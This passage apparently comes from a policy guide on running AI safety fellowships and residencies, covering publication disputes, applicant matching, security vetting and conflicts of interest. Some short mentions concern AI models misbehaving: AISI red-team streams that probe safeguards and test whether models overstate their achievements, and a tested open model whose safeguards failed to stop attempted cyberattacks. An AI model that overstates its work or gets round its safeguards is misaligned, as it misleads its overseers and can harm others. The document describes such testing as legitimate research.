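Some residents keep doing their old job during the residency. They answer the home department's messages all day, still teach their usual courses, and start to miss meetings at the host. Reimbursing the employer doesn't always solve this. The Kent partnership also ran fellowships for council staff and paid for replacements, but nobody was available to hire, and several candidates withdrew because their managers couldn't or wouldn't release them.

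The home organisation should therefore say who will take over each course, committee and student before the residency begins. A professor with doctoral students could keep one fixed day a week for them and refuse other requests. PIBBSS's remote option lets exceptional applicants keep their academic roles, but colleagues can easily interrupt a resident who never leaves the university.

The host can overload a resident too. In Kent, the residents ended up doing much of the partnership's administration. The Canadian programme gives the host at least 70 per cent of a fellow's time and protects up to 30 per cent for academic research. A residency with an independent agenda needs the opposite balance, with perhaps one day a week for the host's requests.

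### Disputes over publication

Disputes over publication tend to appear late, when somebody dislikes a result. In Torbay, the residents evaluated several pilot services that the organisation later ended, and reported the findings only internally. Gradinger and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the published record. They also warn of a conflict of interest if the host pays for the researchers' next contract.

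The pressure could be stronger in AI safety. Suppose a professor in residence at a government institute finds a way round the safeguards of a new model. The developer wants time to fix the flaw, the institute wants the developer to keep sharing its models, and the professor wants to publish. All three have a reasonable case, but the professor is a guest and will probably lose without a written agreement.

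A contract that requires the host to approve every publication, but sets no grounds for refusal and no deadline, makes disputes over publication likely. A better contract would list what the host can remove or delay, such as personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It would give the host a fixed time to respond, perhaps 30 days, and no right to block a finding because it is embarrassing. It could also name an outside expert to settle disagreements about what is dangerous.

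MATS promises to preserve residents' intellectual ownership of their work. At admission, it also requires Incubation residents to submit a publication plan that covers findings that could cause harm if they spread. Some work will have to stay secret whatever the agreement says, and the resident will need a detailed reference for it, as a newcomer in a ministry does. MATS accepts referees' accounts from applicants whose best work is confidential.

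### No funding afterwards

A resident who doesn't know what comes next starts looking for another job long before the residency ends. One researcher in the local authority scheme left after less than a year because of doubts about whether the post would continue. If nobody has set a date for deciding on renewal by the middle of the project, the host should expect its resident to leave early too.

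MATS gives residents four to eight weeks of support after they finish. That helps with a move, but it is a short time in which to find new funding. Applications for MATS's winter intake closed at the end of October for a start in early 2027, so even a fairly quick process takes two months or more. Residents should send applications well before the residency ends.

PIBBSS and Iliad deal with the problem most directly by making a funding proposal the purpose of the residency. A longer residency could set aside time at the halfway point to write a proposal, and the host could decide then whether to pay for an extension. For someone on sabbatical, a written right to return to their old post matters more. The home university should also agree on how much time the researcher will have for AI safety after returning, because a full teaching load could end the new work within a term.

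## Matching applicants with hosts and supervisors

Matching is the procedure that decides which applicant goes to which host. It should keep strong researchers from wasting a year at a good host that needed someone else. Matching takes a lot of staff time, and changing the procedure can change who gets a place.

### Three ways to match

The simplest way to match applicants with hosts is for each host to advertise a project and wait for applications. SPAR, the remote research programme, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and UKRI (2026) had 50 policy fellowship positions. The organisers have little to do because applicants choose which projects to apply for. But advertising favours people who know a field well enough to recognise a suitable project from a short description. UKRI also wants applicants to show that they understand what the host needs, which is easier for academics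 who have already worked with officials. SPAR's mentors review applications as they arrive, so applying early also helps.

Supervisors can instead pick from a common pool. Until 2026, MATS left most of its selection to its streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. This lets supervisors choose people they want to work with, but several may read the same application. Picking from a pool also favours the well connected. MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers are an important sign of fit. In its summer 2026 data, references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked with selection than any other type. Such referees may be better judges of this work, but outsiders can't easily get references from them.

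A central office can also assign people after hearing from both sides. MATS now does this for its whole programme. A British government fellowship does something similar by hand. Staff at PIU (2026) interview each promising applicant and then arrange a meeting with a possible academic mentor. They select only applicants for whom they have a suitable mentor.

Central selection favours people who do well on the office's own criteria, which may differ from what supervisors want. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the programme's central scores with the order in which 25 streams ranked applicants. In about half of the streams the correlation was 0.2 or lower, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. These figures are rough and probably understate the agreement, because most streams ranked only 5 to 13 people, all of whom had already passed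 earlier stages. Even so, it seems wise for an office to use its scores to remove weak applicants and let supervisors rank the rest.

Suppose 100 people apply to ten hosts, and it takes ten minutes to read an application. If each person applies for three advertised projects, the hosts spend 50 hours reading in total. If every host reads every application, they spend about 167 hours. If a central office reads everything once and sends each host ten applications to read, the office and hosts together spend about 33 hours. But each host never sees the other 90 applicants, so nobody is likely to notice the office's mistakes.

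Tests and interviews can take far more time than reading applications. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one MATS stream in summer 2026. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants to the stream completed a five-hour test and six got offers. Applicants spent 435 hours on the test, or more than 72 hours per offer.

### An application to the DSIT Fellowship

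Suppose a professor of machine learning wants to advise the British government. The professor meets DSIT's rules on employment and affiliation, and reads the 2026 list of placements about three weeks before the deadline.

Two of the placements look suitable. One is for a Frontier AI Fellow in the Government Office for Science, who also helps the office use AI in its own work. The other is for an adviser to the copyright team, which also wants expertise in selecting and preparing data. People can apply for more than one placement (DSIT, 2026), so the professor chooses both.

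The application is mainly a CV and a statement of no more than 300 words. If one statement must cover both placements, the professor has 150 words for each, enough to describe one relevant piece of work and how the team could use it. The short form saves applicants and officials time, but it probably favours people with conventional careers, because 300 words leave little room to explain an unusual one. DSIT also sends the applicant's name and stated affiliation to the partner body, such as the British Computer Society, to learn more about their background (DSIT, 2026).

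If the host is interested, it invites the professor to a matching conversation. In the previous round, DSIT (2025) scheduled these from mid-June to mid-July. The host can bring colleagues who would work with the fellow, and DSIT doesn't expect applicants to prepare anything. It would still help the professor to come with questions about which decision the advice will inform, who will use it, and what the last fellow produced. An informal conversation can favour whoever is easiest to talk to, so a host would do well to ask every candidate two or three of the same questions.

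DSIT then chooses the fellows as a group, considering how the conversations went for each placement and the balance and diversity of the cohort. A host may therefore not get its first choice. DSIT doesn't publish how it weighs these factors or what it does if two hosts want the same person.

If DSIT selects the professor, the remaining steps are background checks and designing the project. The adverts are explicitly not job descriptions, and fellows help their hosts decide what the placement will involve. This is useful when an expert can see a better question than the one in the advert. But the host and the fellow may have agreed to the match with different projects in mind. A one-page outline of the first task and its intended reader, written soon after the conversation, would reveal most of these misunderstandings before the professor's university rearranges any teaching.

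### An application to work with AISI through MATS

A newcomer who wants to work with AISI's researchers can apply to MATS instead of to the government. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* describes a stream with six mentors from AISI who attack AI systems' safeguards to find weaknesses. Two of them also supervise a second stream, described in *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, that tests whether models have tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control.

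All applicants to MATS's winter 2027 programme went through the same first stage, which closed on 6 September 2026. They described their background, answered some questions, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. In September, those who advanced in the experimental track took one or two tests of research taste and programming. The programming test took three to five hours. Only those who passed chose streams and answered the mentors' own questions.

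In October and early November, mentors read applications, held interviews or set further tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants also ranked the streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they could apply to any number of streams within the tracks where they had advanced, but would receive only one offer. MATS sent offers by mid-November for a start on 19 January.

Fellows in the red-team stream mostly choose from a set of projects that fit AISI's priorities. They can also propose their own, but the mentors may not accept it. The alignment team presents specific projects when the programme begins, so applicants commit to the team before they know exactly what they will do. The team does publish examples, such as testing how often AI models overstate what they have achieved on long, difficult tasks, and automating the search for situations in which models misbehave.

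AISI gets a lot of research work for its staff's time. MATS finds and screens the applicants, then pays, houses and supports the fellows. The alignment team's mentors offer the usual one to two hours of individual meetings a week, and the fellow works full time for twelve weeks on a question the team chose. Mentors also spend time selecting fellows and preparing projects, and some projects will fail.

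AISI can also see how people work before they apply for its jobs. One of the six red-team mentors is a former MATS fellow, and another did research at LASR Labs. These two cases show that some people move from these programmes to AISI, but not how many.

By using MATS, AISI gives up control of the early stages of selection. Most applicants leave the process before any mentor sees their application, perhaps including some AISI would have wanted. MATS arranges visas for fellows in Berkeley but not for those in London, where the AISI streams are based. The alignment team has only a weak preference for London, so some of its fellows may be able to work from Berkeley. The red-team stream lists only London, which could exclude applicants who have no other way to get a British visa.

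### How deferred acceptance works

A programme that asks applicants and hosts to rank each other needs a rule for turning those rankings into matches. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published one, called deferred acceptance. American hospitals have long used a version of it to recruit newly qualified doctors.

Each researcher first applies to their favourite host. Each host provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to the next host on their lists. A host can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives. Acceptances become final only when nobody has another application to make.

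The result is stable, meaning that no researcher and host would both prefer each other to the partners they got. If the match were unstable, such a pair could abandon it and make their own arrangement.

Suppose researchers A, B and C want places with hosts X, Y and Z, each of which has room for one person.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | X | Y | Z |
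| Researcher B | X | Z | Y |
| Researcher C | Y | X | Z |
| Host X | B | C | A |
| Host Y | A | C | B |
| Host Z | Any order | Any order | Any order |

1. A and B apply to X, and C applies to Y. X keeps B and rejects A, and Y keeps C.
2. A applies to Y, which prefers A and drops C.
3. C applies to X, which prefers B and rejects C.
4. C applies to Z, which has nobody else and accepts.

The final match is A with Y, B with X, and C with Z.

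Placing A with X, B with Z, and C with Y would fail. B prefers X to Z, and X prefers B to A, so B and X would have good reason to make their own arrangement and leave A without a place. An organiser might prefer this match to the stable one because it gives A and C their first choices and B a second choice. In the stable match, only B gets a first choice, and C gets a third.

The rule would also give a worse result if hosts had to make final decisions at once. X would take B and Y would take C in the first round. A would then find Y full and end up with Z, although A would prefer Y to Z and Y would prefer A to C. A could have avoided this by pretending that Y was the first choice. Programmes that make offers as applications arrive give researchers the same reason to misstate their preferences. Under deferred acceptance, when researchers do the applying, they can't gain by misstating their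 preferences, although hosts sometimes can.

No AI safety scheme is publicly known to use deferred acceptance. MATS comes closest, because it collects rankings from both sides and makes a single offer, but it doesn't publish how it combines the rankings. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows that of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, 37 per cent went to their first-choice stream and 61 per cent to one of their top three. Another 17 per cent went to a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they had submitted no list. Deferred acceptance never sends anyone to a host they haven't listed, so at least some of these matches were made another way.

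A good share of people got their top choices in the MATS match, but that doesn't show whether the match was stable, since an unstable match can also give most people what they asked for. MATS could check by looking for applicants and mentors who would both have preferred each other to their actual matches. It could also publish its matching rule, so that applicants know whether it is safe to rank streams by their true preferences.

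### What the model leaves out

Deferred acceptance helps most when there are many hosts. A small government scheme may have only one placement that suits an AI safety specialist, which leaves the specialist with no options to rank. For a handful of places, a coordinator who speaks to everyone can probably find a stable match without an algorithm. The procedure also can't fill a place with someone the host doesn't want. If Z would rather have nobody than C, C goes without a placement and Z's place stays empty.

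The model also takes the number of places at each host as given, but in practice someone has to decide it. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but the programme expected to accept only 80. MATS wanted to divide the places according to experts' opinions of the mentors' research directions. A decision like this can affect an applicant's chances as much as the ranking does.

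Rankings are also unreliable when they are based on little information. An applicant may rank two teams from their names and a few lines of text, then change their mind after hearing what the work is. Hosts should publish example projects, as AISI's alignment team does, and applicants and hosts should speak before submitting their rankings. If a project depends on a decision the host hasn't yet made, the host can describe a second project to offer in case the first can't go ahead.

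People also withdraw after the match. If B takes another job, running the procedure again without B would give A and C their first choices, X and Y. But both would have to move, and Y would lose A, its favourite. X could instead call C, the next person on its list. C would gladly leave Z, and A would stay with Y. This match is also stable, and only one person has to change plans. After offers have gone out, calling the next person usually causes less trouble than starting again, although it favours the hosts.

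A reserve list makes such a replacement possible. In summer 2026, 18 people didn't take up their offers from MATS, and more than three times as many were on its waiting list. But a reserve is useful only if the supervisor with the empty place wants that person. A scheme should therefore keep a short reserve list for each host and tell the people on it when it expires. In an advert for an ordinary job, DSIT allows for a reserve list that lasts up to 12 months, which would cover the gap between annual rounds of a fellowship.

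Hosts also drop out, as three MATS streams did before or during the summer 2026 round. A scheme can save the placement by giving each fellow a second supervisor with related interests, although the project may have to change.

A fellow can also accept a place and then fail the background checks, or wait so long for them that the project is over. The organisers should ask about obvious obstacles, such as the right to work in the country, before anyone submits a ranking. For a post with strict checks, they could check the first reserve at the same time, if that person agrees and knows that a place may never open up.

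### Referring strong applicants to other programmes

An applicant whom one host rejects may suit another. Of the 80 people whom the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream rejected after the five-hour test, 29 per cent, or about 23, were on another MATS stream's list. MATS streams can easily share what they know about an applicant because they belong to one programme, whereas separate programmes usually make applicants start again.

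Some programmes already share applicants. Anthropic also considered some MATS applicants for its own fellowship in summer 2026. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from about 20 organisations and describes other approaches. Horizon Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington, pays their expenses and adds them to lists of promising candidates. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter and invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. Other programmes should do the same, because the field is short of supervisors.

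The main objection to referrals is that programmes may not trust each other's judgement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* also points out that people adapt their applications to each programme, so an application for one may be weak evidence of their fit with another. Staff who have just finished a selection round may also have no time to consider where the people they rejected should go. These are good reasons not to admit referred applicants automatically, but a programme could still send ten people another programme narrowly rejected straight to interview. A useful referral would include the result of a work test and the reason for the rejection, since "no room with this mentor" means something very different from "weak research plan".

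Referrals are less useful when programmes select people at different times. MATS makes its winter offers in November, while DSIT's 2026 applications closed in May, so neither could immediately take applicants the other had narrowly rejected. Referrals would work best between programmes that agree in advance to select people at about the same time, or that each hold back a few places for referred applicants.

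The applicant also has to agree to their application being shared. One reader of the article on rejection letters had received invitations to apply for jobs after ticking the consent boxes on application forms. British data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, so the form should name the organisations that may receive the data, or at least describe them clearly, and say what they will receive and how long they can keep it. The box should start unticked, and applicants should be able to change their mind later and face no disadvantage for refusing. References need separate permission, because a referee may have written frankly for one reader.

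DSIT's current privacy notice lists the government's recruitment service and the applicant's partner body as recipients, but no other fellowship, so DSIT couldn't simply pass applications on. It keeps the data for 18 months before a review, which would give it time to write to strong applicants and ask permission to share their applications.

According to the same article, somebody is already building a shared database. This would make referrals easier but also spread old judgements. If one reviewer marks a student as weak in 2026, other programmes might still see the mark after the student has improved. Such a database should therefore hold only positive recommendations and delete them after about a year.

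Programmes can avoid most of these problems by giving the recommendation to the applicant. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that fellowships provide references for promising people they reject, instead of just telling them that their profile was impressive. The reference could state which stage the person reached, what they did well and whether they were rejected only because there weren't enough places. The applicant then decides who sees it, and the programme doesn't have to share their data.

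## Vetting, nationality rules and conflicts of interest

A researcher who has accepted a place may still be months away from useful work. The host has to confirm their identity and right to work in the country, obtain any security clearance the post needs, and set up their accounts. If the researcher will see an unreleased AI model, its developer may also want a confidentiality agreement. The host must also decide how to handle the researcher's ties to companies and funders, which security checks aren't designed to assess.

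### British security levels

Anyone who works with British government assets must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a basic check that the employer is responsible for. Some posts also need a national security clearance, and the department responsible for the post decides which one. The table, based on the UK government's *National security vetting*, covers the main levels relevant to AI safety.

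| Level | What it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Official information, and secret material only in exceptional cases and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts close to public figures at risk, material useful to terrorists, or unescorted entry to certain sites | BPSS, a questionnaire, the full criminal record, and employers' and Security Service records |
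| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to secret material, and occasional supervised access to top secret material | The CTC checks, plus credit and financial history |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to top secret material | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees |

AISI requires everyone it appoints to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard first, and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check. Only some posts require a higher clearance, which AISI mentions in the adverts. Much of its technical work therefore seems to be open to people who aren't cleared to see state secrets. This makes sense because an unreleased model is usually a company's secret, not the government's. A host that puts every fellow through Security Check or Developed Vetting clearance in case one of them needs it later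 delays the others unnecessarily.

### How long British checks take

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) is the government's main provider of clearances. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), UKSV aimed to complete 85 per cent of routine CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95 days. It had missed these targets every month since August 2021. At the worst points in 2022, it completed only 15 per cent of CTC and SC cases and 7 per cent of DV cases on time.

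In *Government Departments* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that UKSV had consistently met its targets since April 2024. But when asked separately what share of CTC and SC cases it had completed within 25 days in each of the past six months, he gave no figure. UKSV and the departments review the targets regularly, so the current targets may differ from those of 2023. In *Defence* (2026), Jarvis also declined to state the longest recent wait, saying that detailed figures could harm national security. Organisers should therefore ask their own department's security team how long recent cases took.

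If UKSV meets its target by finishing 85 per cent of cases within 25 days, a cohort of ten still has an 80 per cent chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of including at least one late case, assuming the cases are independent. In 2023, departments could ask UKSV to prioritise up to 3 per cent of their requests, or six out of 200, so a fellowship can't rely on getting priority.

*How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?*, a guide from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, estimates that BPSS takes five to ten days and a CTC takes six to eight weeks. The CTC estimate is longer than the official target, perhaps partly because applicants need time to fill in forms and find documents.

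### American clearances

The United States grants clearances for confidential, secret and top secret information. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports official processing times of 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 days for a Top Secret clearance in the last three months of 2025. These figures exclude the slowest 10 per cent of cases. They also cover contractors' staff, and times for federal appointees may differ. A host that needs a fellow with Top Secret clearance should plan for a wait of seven or eight months, or choose someone who already has one.

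NIST's careers page for CAISI doesn't mention a clearance level. The centre works closely with national security agencies, so at least some of its posts probably require a clearance.

### Citizenship and residence

CAISSI employees must be US citizens, according to NIST, which excludes many of the foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies. Cui and colleagues recommend using the IPA to borrow skilled people who live in the United States on temporary visas. A borrowed professor usually remains a university employee, so the citizenship rule might not apply, but the professor should get written confirmation before rearranging a year's teaching. Joint research is a safer route, because CAISSI already has a team that manages university collaborations and the professor wouldn't have to join the centre.

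AISI is more flexible. It may be able to employ people of any nationality, and it encourages applications from people who don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. But someone who has recently moved to Britain can get a job there and still struggle to get a clearance, because British agencies hold few records on them. As a rule of thumb, recruiters often quote three years of UK residence for a CTC, five for an SC and ten for DV, though departments can consider individual cases. An advert should state the clearance a placement needs and the residence the department expects, so that applicants know before they turn down other offers.

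### Peter Wallich's account of AISI

Peter Wallich was a senior adviser on AI risk at AISI and now manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship at Constellation. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he says slow, restrictive clearance processes can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The person who understands a test best may therefore be unable to explain it to the officials who must act on it. A cleared colleague can present the result but may not be able to answer the officials' questions.

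Wallich also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent. This is probably because researchers' papers identify them, so hiding their names also means hiding much of the evidence of their ability. A panel that asks every candidate the same general questions may also not be able to tell an ordinary experiment from a very good one. But these practices are meant to prevent favouritism, which is a real danger in a field where employers rely so much on personal references. A host could keep the first stage anonymous, have a specialist mark a short work sample, and look at publications only for those who pass.

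Wallich also complains that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. This matters more to a newcomer deciding whether to stay in government after a fellowship than to a secondee, whose career is elsewhere.

AISI attracted specialists despite these rules, partly by recruiting more flexibly. It piloted "Class Approvals", which allowed quicker hiring while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. The name suggests that AISI got approval for a group of similar posts rather than for each one separately. This is the view of one former employee, Wallich, who gives no figures for the time saved. Still, the idea would suit a placement scheme well. A department planning ten similar secondments could seek approval for their pay and length together before advertising them, though this would probably not shorten the vetting.

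### Using the months before clearance

Suppose that on 1 March a government institute offers a student a three-month internship to test an unreleased AI model, and vetting takes four months. The student has exams in June and returns to university on 1 October.

| Period | Checks | Work |
|---|---|---|
| March | The institute completes BPSS, and the student fills in the clearance forms | The student and supervisor meet to choose a project |
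| April | UKSV works on the clearance | One paid day a week, repeating a published test on an openly available model |
| May | The clearance continues | One paid day a week, writing code for a new test |
| June | The clearance arrives on 30 June | None, because of exams; the supervisor arranges accounts and the developer's permission |
| July to September | Complete | The student runs the new test on the unreleased model and writes up the results |

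The student does about nine days of paid work in April and May. If learning the tools and planning the test would otherwise take the first three weeks of the internship, this saves more than half of that time. An institute that can't pay anyone before full clearance could ask a university or non-profit partner to employ the student for those days.

The preparation matters even more if the clearance is late. Suppose it takes another six weeks and arrives on 11 August. A student who can't start until then has seven weeks left, and about four after learning the tools. Starting on 1 July instead lets the student spend the first six weeks improving the test on open models and the remaining seven using it on the unreleased model. Even if the clearance never arrives, the student will have a finished project to show employers.

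A newcomer waiting for clearance could work on openly available models, which are good enough for serious work. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind the best American ones. Khanna also writes that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The newcomer could help with similar tests. The supervisor should still check the results before publication, because a method of attack discovered on an open model may also work on others.

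This calendar would not work with average American clearance times. A Secret clearance that took 156 days from 1 March would arrive on 4 August, leaving about eight weeks for the internship. A Top Secret clearance would arrive on 14 October, two weeks after the student had gone back to university. The host would have to make the offer the previous autumn or design an internship that needs no clearance.

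Other placements can start with unrestricted work. A policy fellow can analyse published laws, and an experienced researcher can teach officials. Wallich and a colleague developed AI training at AISI that reached more than 400 civil servants, which suggests plenty of demand for such teaching.

### How a placement creates a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a reason to put another interest ahead of their host's, even if they act honestly. For example, an engineer on loan from an AI company may sincerely believe that the company's way of testing models is best and recommend it to the government, which makes it easier for the company to pass the tests.

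The risk of a conflict of interest is greatest when a secondee helps decide who gets funding. Cui and colleagues note that many IPA assignees work at agencies that award research grants and come from institutions eligible for those grants. They consider this more worrying than an assignment to do basic research.

Someone on a placement can also carry information back to their employer. Suppose an engineer seconded to a testing institute learns that a rival's new model has failed an important safety test and will be two months late. Even if the engineer copies nothing, they will remember this. Back at the company, they may advise colleagues to take more time over their own launch without saying why.

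A funder that doesn't employ the fellow has less direct control than an employer, but can still influence who is chosen and what they work on. A fellow who hopes for another grant may also avoid conclusions the funder would dislike.

### Staff paid for with Eric Schmidt's help

In December 2022, Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Some were IPA assignments with salaries paid by a non-profit that Schmidt funded. The following month, Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of how federal agencies used the IPA and demanded full public transparency. He was concerned about conflicts of interest because Schmidt had large investments in technology companies.

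Cui and colleagues defend Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments as lawful and often useful. A federal ethics law generally bans outside salaries for government employees, but the Office of Government Ethics has explained that sharing costs under an IPA agreement doesn't violate it. Assignees also have to follow federal ethics rules. The article warned that a court case over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding could threaten the assignments, but the Supreme Court upheld that funding in May 2024, which largely removed the threat.

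Agencies lack experts in AI and other technical subjects, and Cui and colleagues also argue that the alternative to borrowing them is sometimes "not governing at all". They accept that outside funding raises fair questions, but object to criticism that treats a researcher on a part-time project the same as an assignee who runs an office.

Both sides have a good case, because one is mostly asking whether the arrangement is legal and the other whether it gives one wealthy person more influence over government than others have. Grassley's demand for information was a reasonable response to that second concern. Ending all outside pay would go much further, and would stop a university from paying part of a professor's salary during an assignment.

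### Meta's grant for open-source fellows

In July 2025, the British government announced that a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute would fund the Open Source AI Fellowship, whose fellows build AI tools for the public sector. *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (Horton, 2025) reports that the fellows were to join DSIT's Incubator for AI in January 2026. The grant was then worth about £740,000, which would pay for eight fellows at the scheme's salary limit of £85,000 if all of it went on salaries.

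The government argues that open-source tools are cheap and that anyone can reuse them. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the scheme "open, practical, and built for public good". Open models can also run entirely on the government's own computers. The Alan Turing Institute's list of possible projects included assistants for sensitive documents, including translation for national security, where the data must never leave secure systems.

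Horton quotes no critics, but an obvious objection is that Meta, which had published the Llama family of open models, stood to gain if government teams got used to building on open models. The scheme had settled on open source before anyone applied, so Meta didn't need to influence individual fellows. A department with no outside money might have compared open and closed models for each task.

The scheme had some protection against this, because the grant went through the Turing Institute and the fellows kept their existing British employers. The tools were also meant to be published, which would make it easier for outsiders to inspect them or to replace one model with another. But Meta was a partner in the programme as well as its donor. DSIT could have reduced the concern by letting fellows choose a closed model when it suited the task better.

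### Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford's case raises the same problem of holding two roles at once, although it concerns a permanent job rather than a placement. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Anthropic's appointment of Clifford as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. Clifford intended to keep the ARIA post.

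Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government about the plan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called it "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, which means staying out of the decisions concerned.

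The government had already assessed the conflict. The science minister replied that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and couldn't use information from ARIA to help the company.

Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced the decision, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). Clifford presented it as a personal choice to keep the new job from distracting from ARIA's work. Both accounts could be true, because criticism from MPs would itself have been a distraction.

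McDonald agreed that Clifford could remain as chair until 6 November, under stricter conditions. ARIA couldn't agree any partnerships with Anthropic during this time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on its use of the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process. The reply doesn't name any circumstances in which recusal would be insufficient.

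ARIA's chair is responsible for the whole agency, so recusal was always going to be difficult. A chair who has to leave the room whenever a decision could affect Anthropic may miss many of the agency's most important discussions. A fellow on one project has a narrower role, so it is easier to find them work that doesn't involve their employer.

### A withdrawn appointment at CAISSI

CAISI lost its new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, probably because Burns's most recent employer was Anthropic. The Commerce Department had chosen Burns, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, but then replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

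The department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department chose Fall. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Khanna's letter describes Burns as "ousted just four days into his tenure". The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can start a job before the paperwork is finished, but they differ on the reason.

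Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Khanna mentions a widespread belief that hostility to the company led to the removal. If so, this was a political decision and not an ordinary application of conflict-of-interest rules. Burns could have sold any shares and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, but would still have been a former employee. A candidate from a company in dispute with the government should ask for final approval at the highest level before resigning. A secondee would have a job to return to, but would also have a closer tie to the company.

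### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Whom it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | The interest itself | People who want to keep their finances private |
| Recusal | A direct decision in favour of an employer or funder | Informal influence, and knowledge of rivals' secrets | Experts whose interests cover most of the host's work |
| Divestment (selling shares) | Personal profit from a decision | Loyalty to an employer, or hope of a job there | Company staff with valuable shares |
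| Waiting period | A direct move between the government and a company it deals with | Knowledge that stays useful after the wait | Newcomers who need a job immediately |
| Pooled funding | Control by a single donor | Interests that all the donors share | Donors who want credit or influence |

Disclosure takes little effort, and a host needs it before it can use most other remedies. Cui and colleagues recommend publishing more information about senior IPA assignees. But disclosure does little if the fellow is the only person in the office who understands the subject, because nobody else can tell whether the advice is biased. Leaving the final decision to a permanent official, another common protection, has the same weakness. The host could ask an outside expert to review the most important advice.

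Recusal works well for a single grant or contract but badly for testing models. Suppose an institute tests models from five companies and borrows an engineer from one of them. Recusing the engineer from their own company's model stops them from favouring it, but they can still see the unreleased models of its four rivals. To protect those models, the institute has to keep the engineer away from all five companies' models. The engineer can still help improve its test methods on open models, and the institute should agree to this limit before it pays for the secondment.

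Divestment can be very expensive for company staff, though it costs nothing for a professor who owns no shares. An engineer who has to give up shares worth £300,000 to take a job at AISI's top salary of £145,000 loses more than two years of that salary. Divestment also doesn't resolve a secondee's conflict of interest, because the secondee still depends on the company for a salary.

Secondees can't serve the usual waiting period before working for an AI company, because they return to their employer as soon as the placement ends. The host can get some of the same benefit by ending their access to confidential material a few months before they leave. The timing depends on how quickly the information loses its value. A rival's launch date is worthless after the launch, while knowledge of a weakness in the institute's tests is useful until someone fixes it. For newcomers, a long ban on working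 for AI companies would rule out many of the jobs the placement was meant to lead to. A host should impose a ban only on newcomers who have seen company secrets, and should keep it short.

Pooled funding would have suited the Meta fellowship. If five donors had each given $200,000 and the Turing Institute had chosen the subject, Meta would have had much less influence over the choice of open source as the subject. The scheme could also have kept four-fifths of its money if one donor had left. A pool funded only by AI companies would still be a poor way to pay fellows who work on regulating those companies, so it would also need some public or charitable money.

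A scheme should ask about employers, funders and shareholdings on the application form, before matching people with hosts. In Clifford's case, officials agreed the first safeguards in about a month or less, much faster than many security clearances. An ordinary fellow's case should be simpler. Someone outside the team that wants the fellow should make the decision, because the team has a reason to overlook problems. The host should publish the main safeguards when it announces the placement, whereas Onwurah had to write to the government to find out what it had agreed with Clifford.

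## Why announced government schemes stall

A scheme can lose one fellow to a failed security check or a conflict of interest, but whole schemes can also fail, often for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Governments announce how many places they hope to fill, while hosts care how many people are at work some months later. These numbers can differ a lot, as they did in several American schemes from 2025 and 2026. In Britain, a reorganisation has made it hard to find out how many people are at work.

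### The US Tech Force

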